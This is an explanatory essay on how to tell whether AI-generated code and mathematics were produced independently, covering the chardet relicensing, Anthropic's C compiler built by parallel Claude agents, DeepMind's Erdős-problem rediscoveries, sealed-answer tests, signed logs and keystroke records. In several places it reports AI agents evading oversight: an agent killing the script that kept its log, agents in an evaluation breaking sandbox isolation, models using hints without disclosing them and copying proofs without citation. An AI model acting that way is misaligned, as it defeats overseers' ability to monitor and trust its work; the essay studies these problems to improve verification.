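On 24 March 2026 Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which does not require users to keep a copyright notice. He wanted to avoid the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code, and 0BSD has no conditions that would become unenforceable if nobody can. Meeker calls this a red herring on infringement, because giving up rights in the new code does not affect any rights Pilgrim may have in the old code.

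The maintainers also revised the changelog entry for 7.0.0, which first listed the release as MIT-licensed. A later edition (chardet, 2026) listed it as 0BSD-licensed and credited Blanchard alone, and by April the entry credited "Dan Blanchard via Claude". Blanchard had never hidden Claude's part in the work, so this looks like tidying up. But anyone relying on the changelog to learn how the release was made would get a different answer depending on when they read it. By 14 August, chardet had reached version 7.6.0 with no further change of licence.

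Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's newer computers, is now moving in the opposite direction, from the MIT licence to the GPL, a stricter relative of the LGPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) describes the change as a response to LLM-assisted licence laundering. A Russian-language report, *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), adds that makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories. Some had published it without credit or used AI tools to rewrite it and hide where it came from.

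The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim against people who copy or adapt its code, but not against anyone who writes an equivalent program independently. To use that claim against an AI rewrite, Asahi would have to show that the rewrite is a copy. A company that wants to hide its source has no reason to publish its transcripts.

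## A C compiler written without internet access

Without internet access, Blanchard's subagents could not have fetched the old chardet code from GitHub. In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with this restriction, in which a team of Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access at any point during its development.

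The agents could have copied from any of the many existing C compilers, whereas in the chardet case Claude was replacing one particular program. The source code of the best-known C compilers, GCC and Clang, is public. Clang is built on LLVM, a set of components that compilers for many other languages also use.

### How the agents worked

Carlini ran 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents at once. Each worked in a container, a sandbox with its own files, and exchanged code with the others through a shared git repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the repository and removed the file when it finished. A new session then started in a fresh container. Sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes.

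He wrote the instructions and much of the testing machinery, and let the agents decide what to work on. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they took in 2 billion tokens and produced 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

The resulting compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust code. It could compile version 6.9 of Linux for three families of processors, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But its output was less efficient than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off, and new features frequently broke old ones. The agents also never got the compiler to generate compact enough 16-bit code for starting Linux on x86 machines. The code it generated was over 60 kilobytes and the Linux limit is 32, so the compiler called GCC for that step.

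GCC had a larger part in the testing. When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore used a script to compile most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files built by the new compiler. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If one file out of 1,000 were faulty, halving the candidates each time would find it in about ten builds.

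From a test of this kind, an agent learns only whether the system worked, which is far too little to convey GCC's source code. An agent that can run GCC directly can learn much more, because GCC will print the instructions it generates for any C program. This output shows what GCC does, but not how its source code does it. The first team in a human clean room may study an old program in much the same way, but it passes on only a written specification that an examiner can read.

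### What was inside the sandbox

On Hacker News, the user fuhsnn wrote that the agents had the source code of several C compilers in their working directory, including the small compiler chibicc. They also had GNU binutils, which contains an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. The files were test material, since a C compiler written in C is a good program to try compiling. The user argued that nobody could prove Claude hadn't taken anything from them.

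The project's own description makes the claim plausible. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler* lists TCC, another C compiler, among the programs that the new compiler can build, and building TCC requires its source code. The description does not establish when that code became available or whether an agent read it.

Ordinary tools can also bring source material into a sandbox. A normal GCC installation includes many plain-text header files, which declare the functions available to a program. The Rust compiler, which the agents needed to build their program, uses LLVM and can print LLVM's intermediate representation. This is the form a program takes between source code and machine instructions.

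Carlini had used the same project to test earlier Claude models. A contributor to the comp.compilers newsgroup suspected, in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler* (2026), that the prompts drew on experience from those attempts. The following table lists the ways an existing compiler could have influenced the new one.

| Route | Closed by cutting off the internet? | Evidence that would help |
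|---|---|---|
| Downloading source code during the run | Yes, if the block worked | The network settings and a list of attempted connections |
| Reading source code supplied as test material | No | A list of the sandbox's contents and an access log |
| Studying GCC's output | No | A log of the commands each agent ran |
| Reading notes by an agent that had seen a source | No | The logs of all the agents |
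| Following hints in the prompts or tests | No | The prompts and tests |
| Recalling a compiler from training | No | A training record or tests of the model's memory |

The notes that agents leave in the shared repository are easy to overlook. Suppose one agent reads chibicc and writes a note on how to parse a difficult construction, and another agent follows it a week later. The second agent's work derives from chibicc, even though its log contains no source code from another compiler.

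### The dispute over the term "clean room"

A commenter on the forum Tildes, in a thread titled *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, compared the experiment to letting engineers read compiler source code for months and then locking them in a room without internet. On Hacker News, geraneum likewise thought the term was "really pushing it" for a model trained on the internet.

They are right about the usual meaning, because the sandbox limited only what Claude could fetch while it worked, not what it had already seen. Carlini stated what he meant by the term, so he did not hide the difference. But a reader who knows the term from disputes like Altai's would also take it as a claim about what Claude had seen before the project.

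Some replies defend what Claude did without defending the term. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) finds it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for learning from earlier ones, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. This is a good argument that learning from public code is acceptable, but it does not show that Claude worked independently of that code, and Lattner thinks it did not.

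Another reply is that Claude could not have recited the compiler. logicprog, a user in beardyw's thread, pointed out that the compilers in its training data were almost certainly written in C rather than Rust. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data, so a program ported from C usually needs a different structure. This makes line-by-line copying unlikely, but a programmer can still carry over the algorithms and the way the program is divided into parts. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, notes that current models seem very good at translating concepts between programming languages.

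When Carlini published his post, the agents' assembler was still buggy. The programmer antirez, whom Blanchard quoted in defence of chardet, argues in his reply to the experiment that writing an assembler is mechanical, so a model able to unpack its training data should have found it easy. According to the project's later description, the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default, so the agents evidently got the assembler working with more effort. That is more consistent with ordinary engineering, as antirez describes it, than with recitation. However, a model could remember the design of an assembler and still need many attempts to get the details right.

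Earlier models' results also support Carlini. He says that previous Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large project. GCC and LLVM were public long before any of these models existed, so unless Opus 4.6 had memorized much more of them, better programming ability probably accounts for most of the improvement.

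### Comparisons with existing compilers

Lattner read the published code and its history, and concluded that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He pointed to features of the compiler's intermediate representation that LLVM developers would recognise, such as the GetElementPtr instruction, which calculates the address of an item inside a larger piece of data.

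The name GetElementPtr is better evidence of LLVM's influence than the compiler's overall design. Carlini had asked for an intermediate representation in SSA form, where each variable is assigned only once, and that form is common in compilers. He would not have needed to ask for GetElementPtr, and a programmer unfamiliar with LLVM would be unlikely to choose that name. But the name appears in LLVM's documentation and many tutorials, so it shows that Claude knew LLVM's design, not that it copied LLVM's code. Lattner would need matching passages to support his claim of large-scale translation, and he presents none.

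He also mentions reports that the compiler's standard headers and utility code strongly resemble existing ones. Headers have to use the names that other programs expect, so much of the resemblance may be unavoidable. The headers' comments and the order of their contents would be more informative. If those matched GCC's, Claude could have remembered them or read them from the GCC installation.

Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, also suspected copying at first because the code was so well organised. He searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches, as he reports in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). The style seemed to him unlike a human compiler writer's, with long chains of functions that end in a single trivial assignment. His search is evidence that those comments were not copied verbatim, but it could not have detected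 a translation from C to Rust.

The compiler's faults are evidence that it is not a close translation of GCC or Clang. Jones found that it accepts many invalid programs, including ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. GCC and Clang reject such programs, and a faithful translation would probably have kept the checks. Agents trying to pass a test suite of mostly valid programs would have had little reason to write those checks.

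Regehr reaches a similar result with valid programs. He cites tests with two random program generators built by his research group, in which the compiler silently produced wrong output for 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. He then found 11 bugs himself and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix them, after which about 200,000 tests with each generator produced no further errors. Most of the bugs were mistakes he would expect from someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and he does not think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

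Neither set of faults is much evidence about smaller compilers, which are more likely to share them. The user fuhsnn reported that the new compiler behaved like chibicc in about 30 edge cases and found it hard to believe that chibicc had no influence. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases fuhsnn tried and how often other small compilers behave the same way. Agreement is not evidence of influence where the C standard dictates the result. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence, as Intel argued about NEC's microcode.

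If chibicc did influence the new compiler, Claude could have learned it in training or opened it in the test folder, and the finished code would look the same either way. An access log could help distinguish the two, and a reply to fuhsnn suggested that Anthropic release one. The repository's public history contains what the agents wrote but has no record of which files they read.

### A second experiment with supplied documents

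Antirez was dissatisfied with Carlini's method, so he ran a smaller experiment. He had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, an old processor. The emulator imitates the chip so that software written for it can run on a modern computer.

One session searched the web for documentation and extracted the facts into text files. He then deleted that session, in case it had seen source code, and started another with only those files, some test programs and his own specification. He forbade the new session to use the internet or search the disk for similar code, and watched it work. Within 30 minutes it had written about 1,200 lines of C that passed two demanding test suites. He then told fresh sessions of Claude Code and Codex that the program was probably stolen and asked them to compare it with the major Z80 emulators. He attributes all the similarities they found to common techniques or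 to the chip itself.

The text files work like the specification in a human clean room, and antirez published them, so anyone can check them for copied code. But the final comparison would catch a reworked copy only if the two agents recognised it, and the model used in the writing session may have learned other Z80 emulators in training.

He suggests repeating the experiment without any documentation, which he did not have time to do. If Claude still got the chip's undocumented instructions right, it must have known about them from training. If it failed, it had probably relied on the documents in the original experiment, although it could still have remembered parts of other emulators.

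### When "no network" counts as evidence

A lack of internet access is good evidence against run-time copying only if the overseer has a complete inventory of the sandbox and the model cannot change the restrictions or edit the log.

The inventory has to cover test projects, installed tools and their headers, and anything left over from earlier attempts. Carlini's post does not include such an inventory. The simplest way to handle compiler source code in the test material would be to exclude it. A separate machine could try to build TCC with the agents' compiler and return only the error messages, though these might still quote a few lines of the source.

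Restrictions also need enforcement from outside the container, whereas antirez relied on a rule and his own attention. Carlini does not explain how he blocked the internet. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so the block presumably had to allow traffic to them while stopping the rest. An overseer would also have to switch off any search tool that runs on the provider's side, because a block on the container would not affect it. Isolation failed in 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

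The log is the weakest part of the published set-up. Carlini's script starts Claude with its permission checks off and saves each session's output to a file. In one session, Claude accidentally ran a command that killed the script. An agent that can kill the script that keeps the log can probably change the log too. The script also names each file after the latest saved change to the code, so if a session saved no changes and the next one used the same folder, the second log would overwrite the first.

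A better log was technically possible. Everything Claude reads has to pass through Anthropic's servers, which could keep a copy that no agent can change or delete. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic, which also built the model and published the result. They would need a way to search the log, since reading just the agents' output would take roughly 7,000 hours, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Searching for the names of known compiler projects would be much faster, but would miss any that the inventory had left out.

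## Solutions to Erdős problems that were already in the literature

An examiner can search a long log much faster if she knows which source to look for. Researchers at Google DeepMind had this advantage after their mathematics agent, Aletheia, solved several supposedly open problems that turned out to have been solved already.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started ErdosProblems.com, a website that lists them and tracks progress. A problem counts as "open" there if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems the site listed as open.

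*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia's built-in verifier, which checks arguments written in ordinary prose, accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. However, 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, so only 13 solved the intended problem.

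The February 2026 version of the paper counts 4 of the 13 as apparently new, 2 of which cover only part of a problem, and 4 as independent rediscoveries. For the other 5, Aletheia pointed to an existing solution. The number of new solutions was once as high as 9, and it fell because the researchers kept finding earlier work, not because they found mistakes. A survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), still gives an earlier count of 5 new solutions and 8 existing ones.

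Feng and colleagues treat even the current figure as an upper limit. They think it plausible that mathematicians found the remaining solutions years ago and never published them because the results seemed too minor. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took the team longer than any other step.

### What the logs showed about four rediscoveries

A single citation can show that Aletheia found a solution in the literature rather than rediscovering it. For Erdős-333, Aletheia went through the argument of a 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman and cited the paper only at the end. Without that citation, the researchers would have had to check the log for signs that Aletheia had used the paper.

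In the four rediscoveries, Aletheia did not cite the earlier solution. The researchers scanned its reasoning logs and concluded that it had not taken the solution directly from the source.

| Problem | Earlier solution | What the log search found | Could the source have been in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-397 | A 2012 question for selecting China's olympiad team | No direct use of it | Yes, it was on a public forum |
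| Erdős-659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | Aletheia did not open the post | Yes |
| Erdős-935 | A website comment of 20 November 2025 | Aletheia did not open the page | No, the comment came after the base model's cutoff |
| Erdős-1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Aletheia did not open the paper but often mentioned its sequel | Yes |

Feng and colleagues concede that Aletheia could have absorbed a solution in training or through intermediate sources, and that they could not detect this, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The judge thought something similar had happened to George Harrison, but nobody could search Harrison's memory the way a developer can search a model's training data.

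**Erdős-397** is about central binomial coefficients. The k-th one, written C(k) here, is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k, so C(2) is 6 and C(3) is 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal without using the same one twice. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because the following equation holds for every k from 3 upwards:

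C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

When k is 3, the general equation becomes 20 × 70 × C(50) = 6 × 924 × C(49). The two sides are equal because C(50) / C(49) and (6 × 924) / (20 × 70) are both 3.96. The general equation takes a few lines of algebra to check, but finding it requires some ingenuity or remembering it from somewhere else.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system later jointly produced the same counterexample. The agreement could mean that this is a natural solution, or that both sets of models had learned it from the same source. The problem then turned out to be essentially identical to one from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a forum discussion of the test, one poster had called it too easy.

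Competition problems on public forums are an obvious source of training data for a mathematics model, so there is a serious possibility that Aletheia recalled the solution from training. An extraction test on the forum discussion might have found a memorized solution, but finding none would have been weak evidence against recall, especially since Aletheia could have learned the trick without the wording.

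Erdős-1089 asks how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart but four cannot, so it takes four points to guarantee two distances. Aletheia proved that when d is large, the number is close to d^(n−1)/(n−1)!. For three distances in 100 dimensions, this formula gives 5,000, and Aletheia's proof shows the answer is between 5,051 and 5,152.

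Aletheia took the upper limit from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, which it cited. For the lower limit, it built a large set of points from strings of zeros and ones. The team's experts eventually found that Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. The 1983 paper is the sequel to the 1981 paper.

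Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of subconscious plagiarism. The log shows that Aletheia could draw on this line of research. But the 1983 result gives half of the answer, and Aletheia's argument for the other half is short, so it could have derived that half without using the remark.

**Erdős-659** is less clear-cut because the earlier source, a blog post by Adam Sheffer, was incomplete. It did not deal with one of the arrangements of four points that a full solution has to exclude. Aletheia excluded that arrangement, so it did more than repeat the post, though it could still have learned the main idea there.

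### Checking both the log and the training cutoff

The evidence of independence is strongest for Erdős-935, which Feng and colleagues originally counted as new. The problem concerns the "powerful part" of a number, what remains after removing every prime factor that occurs only once. For example, 8 × 9 × 10 = 720 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 2⁴ × 3² = 144. Aletheia answered one of the problem's three questions by showing that the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed any fixed multiple of n².

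Aletheia used solutions of the equation x² − 8y² = 1 to find consecutive numbers that equal their own powerful parts, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. Such a pair, n and n + 1, already contributes more than n² to the powerful part. Aletheia then showed how to choose the pair so that n + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime, which contributes a further factor as large as needed.

After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on the page of another problem, Erdős-367. He posted it after the base model's knowledge cutoff and less than two weeks before the Aletheia run began. The researchers checked the log and confirmed that Aletheia had not opened that page. They still reclassified the solution as a rediscovery, which reduced the number of new solutions from 5 to 4.

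Here the log is evidence that Aletheia did not access van Doorn's comment during the run, and the date suggests that it did not see the comment in training. The base model's cutoff does not by itself rule out exposure in later stages of training, but there was very little time for the comment to be included in them. Both checks apply only to this comment, however. Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so Aletheia may have learned all its components from older sources.

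The check was possible because the researchers still had the logs two months later, when van Doorn told them what to look for. Future discoveries of this kind may be harder to follow. *From Solvers to Research* reports that the community wiki Terence Tao set up to track AI results on the Erdős problems is no longer updated and that its data end on 30 June 2026.

Another of Google DeepMind's internal models solved a stronger version of Erdős-75 with essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper, which the model did not cite. The researchers had difficulty establishing from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it. They no longer needed an answer once outside experts told them that Erdős himself had misstated the problem in the paper the website took it from.

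### Why formal proof checking does not help

Some AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The checker accepts a proof if each step follows from earlier steps and results already in its library. It has no information about where the proof came from, so it would accept a copied solution to Erdős-397 as readily as an independent one. It also cannot check whether the Lean version of a question matches what Erdős meant. Misinterpreting the question was the problem with 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers.

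*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof by Aristotle and describes the problem as the first from Bloom's list that an AI solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found. Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but not that the AI had worked alone. For a time, some people mistakenly thought that one of the AI's outputs relied on a human's mathematical observation. Tao's vouching for the result helped establish agreement that it was autonomous.

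Even an autonomous proof can draw heavily on earlier work. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the Erdős-728 result and is also one of Aletheia's evaluators, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. Feng and colleagues think the mathematician Carl Pomerance's work inspired it.

### How far written reasoning shows what a model used

The logs in the Aletheia study contain the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. If the reasoning names a source, that is good evidence that the model knew about it. OpenAI used GPT-5.2's reasoning to catch it recalling a fix in tests of SWE-bench Verified. But if the reasoning names no source, the model may still have used one.

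Researchers can test whether a model uses information without mentioning it in its reasoning by putting a hint in the prompt. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, they know it used the hint and can check whether it said so. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them. Hints are easier to test than remembered theorems because the experimenter knows exactly what the model saw. With Erdős-397, nobody knows whether the model used a remembered result.

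An examiner could look for signs of a search. In Christiano's oracle example, an honest search leaves a long run of failed candidates. If Aletheia had tried many products of binomial coefficients before finding one that worked, that would be some evidence that it didn't remember the answer. If it had written down 8k² − 8k + 2 at once, memory would be more likely. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because a model may need several attempts to reconstruct something it half remembers, and an expert may see a good idea immediately.

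### Problems with unpublished solutions

One way to avoid remembered solutions is to give a model questions whose answers nobody has published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each, and had never posted the answers online or presented them in a talk.

They encrypted the answers and announced that they would release them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. Until then, a model could search the whole internet without finding them. Allowing search makes the test more realistic than one in a sandbox, since mathematicians also look things up.

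The group's preliminary tests on commercial models sent its questions to the companies that train those models. The mathematicians therefore turned off the setting that lets companies train on their conversations, but they noted that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

The first batch did not produce a reliable score. Anyone could take part, the organisers did not grade the answers, and nobody verified how much people had helped the models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and notes that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. Sealing the answers had dealt with copying from the published solution, but the organisers still depended on participants to share complete transcripts.

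For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. Each system received ten problems on a fresh machine and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. It had to log its inputs, outputs and reasoning. The organisers have accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they published the logs, so outsiders can at least inspect them.

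About 30 mathematicians graded 39 anonymised answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Some of the arguments differed from the human ones. For a problem about random processes, one system found a correct approach that was new to the referees and impressed them.

Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, had already published a solution to a similar problem, and three systems solved the new one by adapting his earlier proof. Several answers followed his paper's wording, in places line by line, and reused his labels and terms such as "T-patterns" without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they would have flagged a similar submission from a human for plagiarism.

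The organisers had tried to avoid such overlap. They dropped two candidate problems after preliminary tests, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a paper that quickly led to the answer. But "unpublished" means only that a particular proof is unavailable. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", which overstates the novelty of Problem 2.

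A content-based check found copying that keeping the answers secret could not prevent. The systems had limited internet access and could fetch papers, so they could have read Schwartz's paper during the test or remembered it from training. The logs could help establish which happened.

A sealed problem also works only once, because later models may train on its solution after it is public. The method can't be applied to an open problem, which has no known answer to seal. It can show that a model is able to find a proof it has never seen. This makes an independent solution to an Erdős problem more believable, but it does not show that any particular solution was independent.

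### The record behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, with a much less detailed record of how its model had produced them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

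OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release. The group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. OpenAI followed this advice only in part:

| Evidence | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Model | Not named, and not available to the public |
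| Prompts | None |
| Reasoning | Abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| Computing power | An average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, without figures for each problem |
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Formal proofs | Lean versions of about 42% of the main results |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model's name was missing and that the advisory group had not endorsed the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the release included the model's reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* and the Free Press Journal both report that there were only ten summaries.

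The number of attempted problems shows that OpenAI selected the manuscripts from a larger set of attempts, but it does not show how many of the results were already in the literature. For Aletheia, 9 of the 13 correct solutions were already there. That proportion may not hold for a different model and different problems, but it is a good reason to check whether OpenAI's results had also been published before.

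A mathematician who finds an earlier proof of one of OpenAI's results usually cannot repeat the check that Google DeepMind's researchers made for Erdős-935. No reasoning has been published for 362 of the families, and an abridged summary of the others may omit the passage she needs. OpenAI could search the full logs for her, but she would have to trust its answer.

OpenAI's earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented results on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. When OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, it promised better citations in future.

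OpenAI also said that nearly every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Replication would test whether a single prompt is enough, but it would not rule out that the model had memorized an earlier proof.

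## Signed images, typing logs and attested model runs

When OpenAI searches its own logs for an earlier proof, outsiders have to trust that nobody has edited them. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust by making later edits detectable. Camera makers already sign photographs for this reason, and AI developers have built systems that prove which model produced a reply. Schools can use a less formal record, a log of the keys a student pressed while writing an essay.

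### From a log to a signed record

The basic tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, the one-way function in Arbital's example. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash, so an overseer who holds only the hash of a log can later hash the log she receives and check whether the two hashes match.

A program that keeps a growing log can hash each entry together with the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain. The table below uses a toy hash function that gives each event a number, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the event's number, squares the result and keeps the last four digits. The chain starts from 0.

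| Event | Event's number | Link in the full log | Link after deleting the second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 14 | 0196 | 0196 |
| Open an old source file | 52 | 7776 | (deleted) |
| Write new code | 33 | 6225 | 4025 |

An overseer who holds the last link, 6225, can tell that the shortened log is not the original. The toy function has only 10,000 possible links, compared with 2^256 for SHA-256, so a cheat could quickly find another set of events that ends in 6225.

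Whoever keeps a chained log can still delete an entry and recalculate all the later links. Chaining helps only if someone else receives the last link before the keeper has a reason to change anything. That link also shows whether the keeper has cut entries off the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

The log's keeper signs it by combining the last link with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A certificate signed by another organisation identifies the person, company or device the key belongs to.

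A signer can still put a false date on a record. To get a trusted timestamp, she sends only the record's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. The timestamp shows that the record existed by that time, but the record could be much older. To rule that out, the overseer can supply a random number at the start of the run and require it in the first entry, since nobody could have known it earlier.

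Even with all these precautions, a signed record can be false or incomplete. If a harness never records web searches, its log will omit them and still be validly signed. Timestamps on Blanchard's chardet transcripts would not have revealed a missing session. A developer could also run an agent ten times, sign all ten logs and publish only the cleanest. She could not do this unnoticed if she had to register each run before it began.

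### Content Credentials and the Nikon case

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records, known as Content Credentials, to images and other media. Each record, called a manifest, contains assertions about the file, such as which device captured it or what edits someone made. It also contains a hash of the image, and the signature covers both the hash and the assertions. If anyone changes the image or an assertion, verification fails.

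A manifest can include an assertion that a generative model made the image. The assertion is useful when the company that runs the image generator adds it, but it relies on the company being truthful and does not identify the pictures the model was trained on. A missing manifest is not evidence of anything, because most images never had one and software can remove it.

Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations that manages provenance records, issues certificates, applies trusted timestamps and verifies an image's history. It covers two camera models and began in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It is meant to preserve the record from capture to publication, so an editor can trace a picture back to the camera.

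Nikon's C2PA service shows how such a system can fail. The Z6III became compatible with the service on 27 August 2025 and was, according to Nikon, the first product to support it. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported that the company had suspended the service by 5 September. A contributor to that site, known as Horshack, had found a flaw that let a Z6III put a valid signature on an image it should not have signed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture.

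Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate means that people should stop trusting its key, but it doesn't erase the key from the camera, so cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Websites for checking Content Credentials also kept accepting the false signatures. The C2PA software could check for revoked certificates, but heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the standard procedure did not include that check and that Nikon could not change this itself.

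The signatures were mathematically valid throughout, but people wrongly took them to mean that the camera had photographed the scene in the picture. Revoking all the certificates also meant that people could no longer rely on the signatures on honest photographs. Normally an editor can use timestamps to keep trusting signatures made before someone compromised the key. Here the flaw came to light within days of the launch and may have existed from the start, in which case no signature was early enough to trust.

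Even a camera without this flaw offers limited evidence of originality. If someone photographs a print of another photographer's picture, the camera can still accurately record the time and settings of the new photograph.

### Typing records of student essays

Software that checks a finished essay for AI writing can wrongly flag an honest student's work, and it needs updating as new models come out. Some teachers therefore look at how the student produced the text, which writing tools such as Grammarly Authorship can record. The most detailed record, a keystroke log, contains every key press with its time and cursor position.

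Copying and pasting is easy to see in a typing log, but it is harder to tell whether a student who typed every word was composing or copying from somewhere else. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Crossley and colleagues tested whether typing patterns could distinguish the two. They paid people online to write argumentative essays in up to 30 minutes, without reference materials, and logged their typing. From 4,992 essays they chose 500 of higher quality, and paid other people to copy each one word for word.

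The two groups typed very differently:

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Ratio of final text to all text typed | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Crossley and colleagues trained a classifier on 70% of the 1,000 essays, using 65 such measures, and tested it on the other 300. It classified 297 correctly (99%). Their table and text are inconsistent on whether one or two of the three errors were honest essays classified as copies. The text discusses two such essays, whose writers had made 0 and 3 insertions. The researchers thought these writers might have planned carefully or used an early AI model, but could not determine which from the logs.

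When few students copy, a large share of the students flagged by a classifier with 99% accuracy can be innocent. If 20 of 1,000 students copy their essays and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time for both groups, it will flag about 20 copyists and about 10 of the 980 honest students, so about a third of those flagged will be innocent. The error rate in schools may also be higher, because the copyists in the experiment were told to copy exactly and had no reason to hide it.

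Later results were weaker. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) compared genuine writing with AI-assisted writing. Its detector was right 74.98% to 85.72% of the time in tests specific to one condition, and 52.24% to 80.54% of the time in other tests. The lowest figure is close to guessing if about half the samples were genuine. According to the Korean study's summary of other research, a key challenge is to build detectors that work across different users, devices and ways of cheating.

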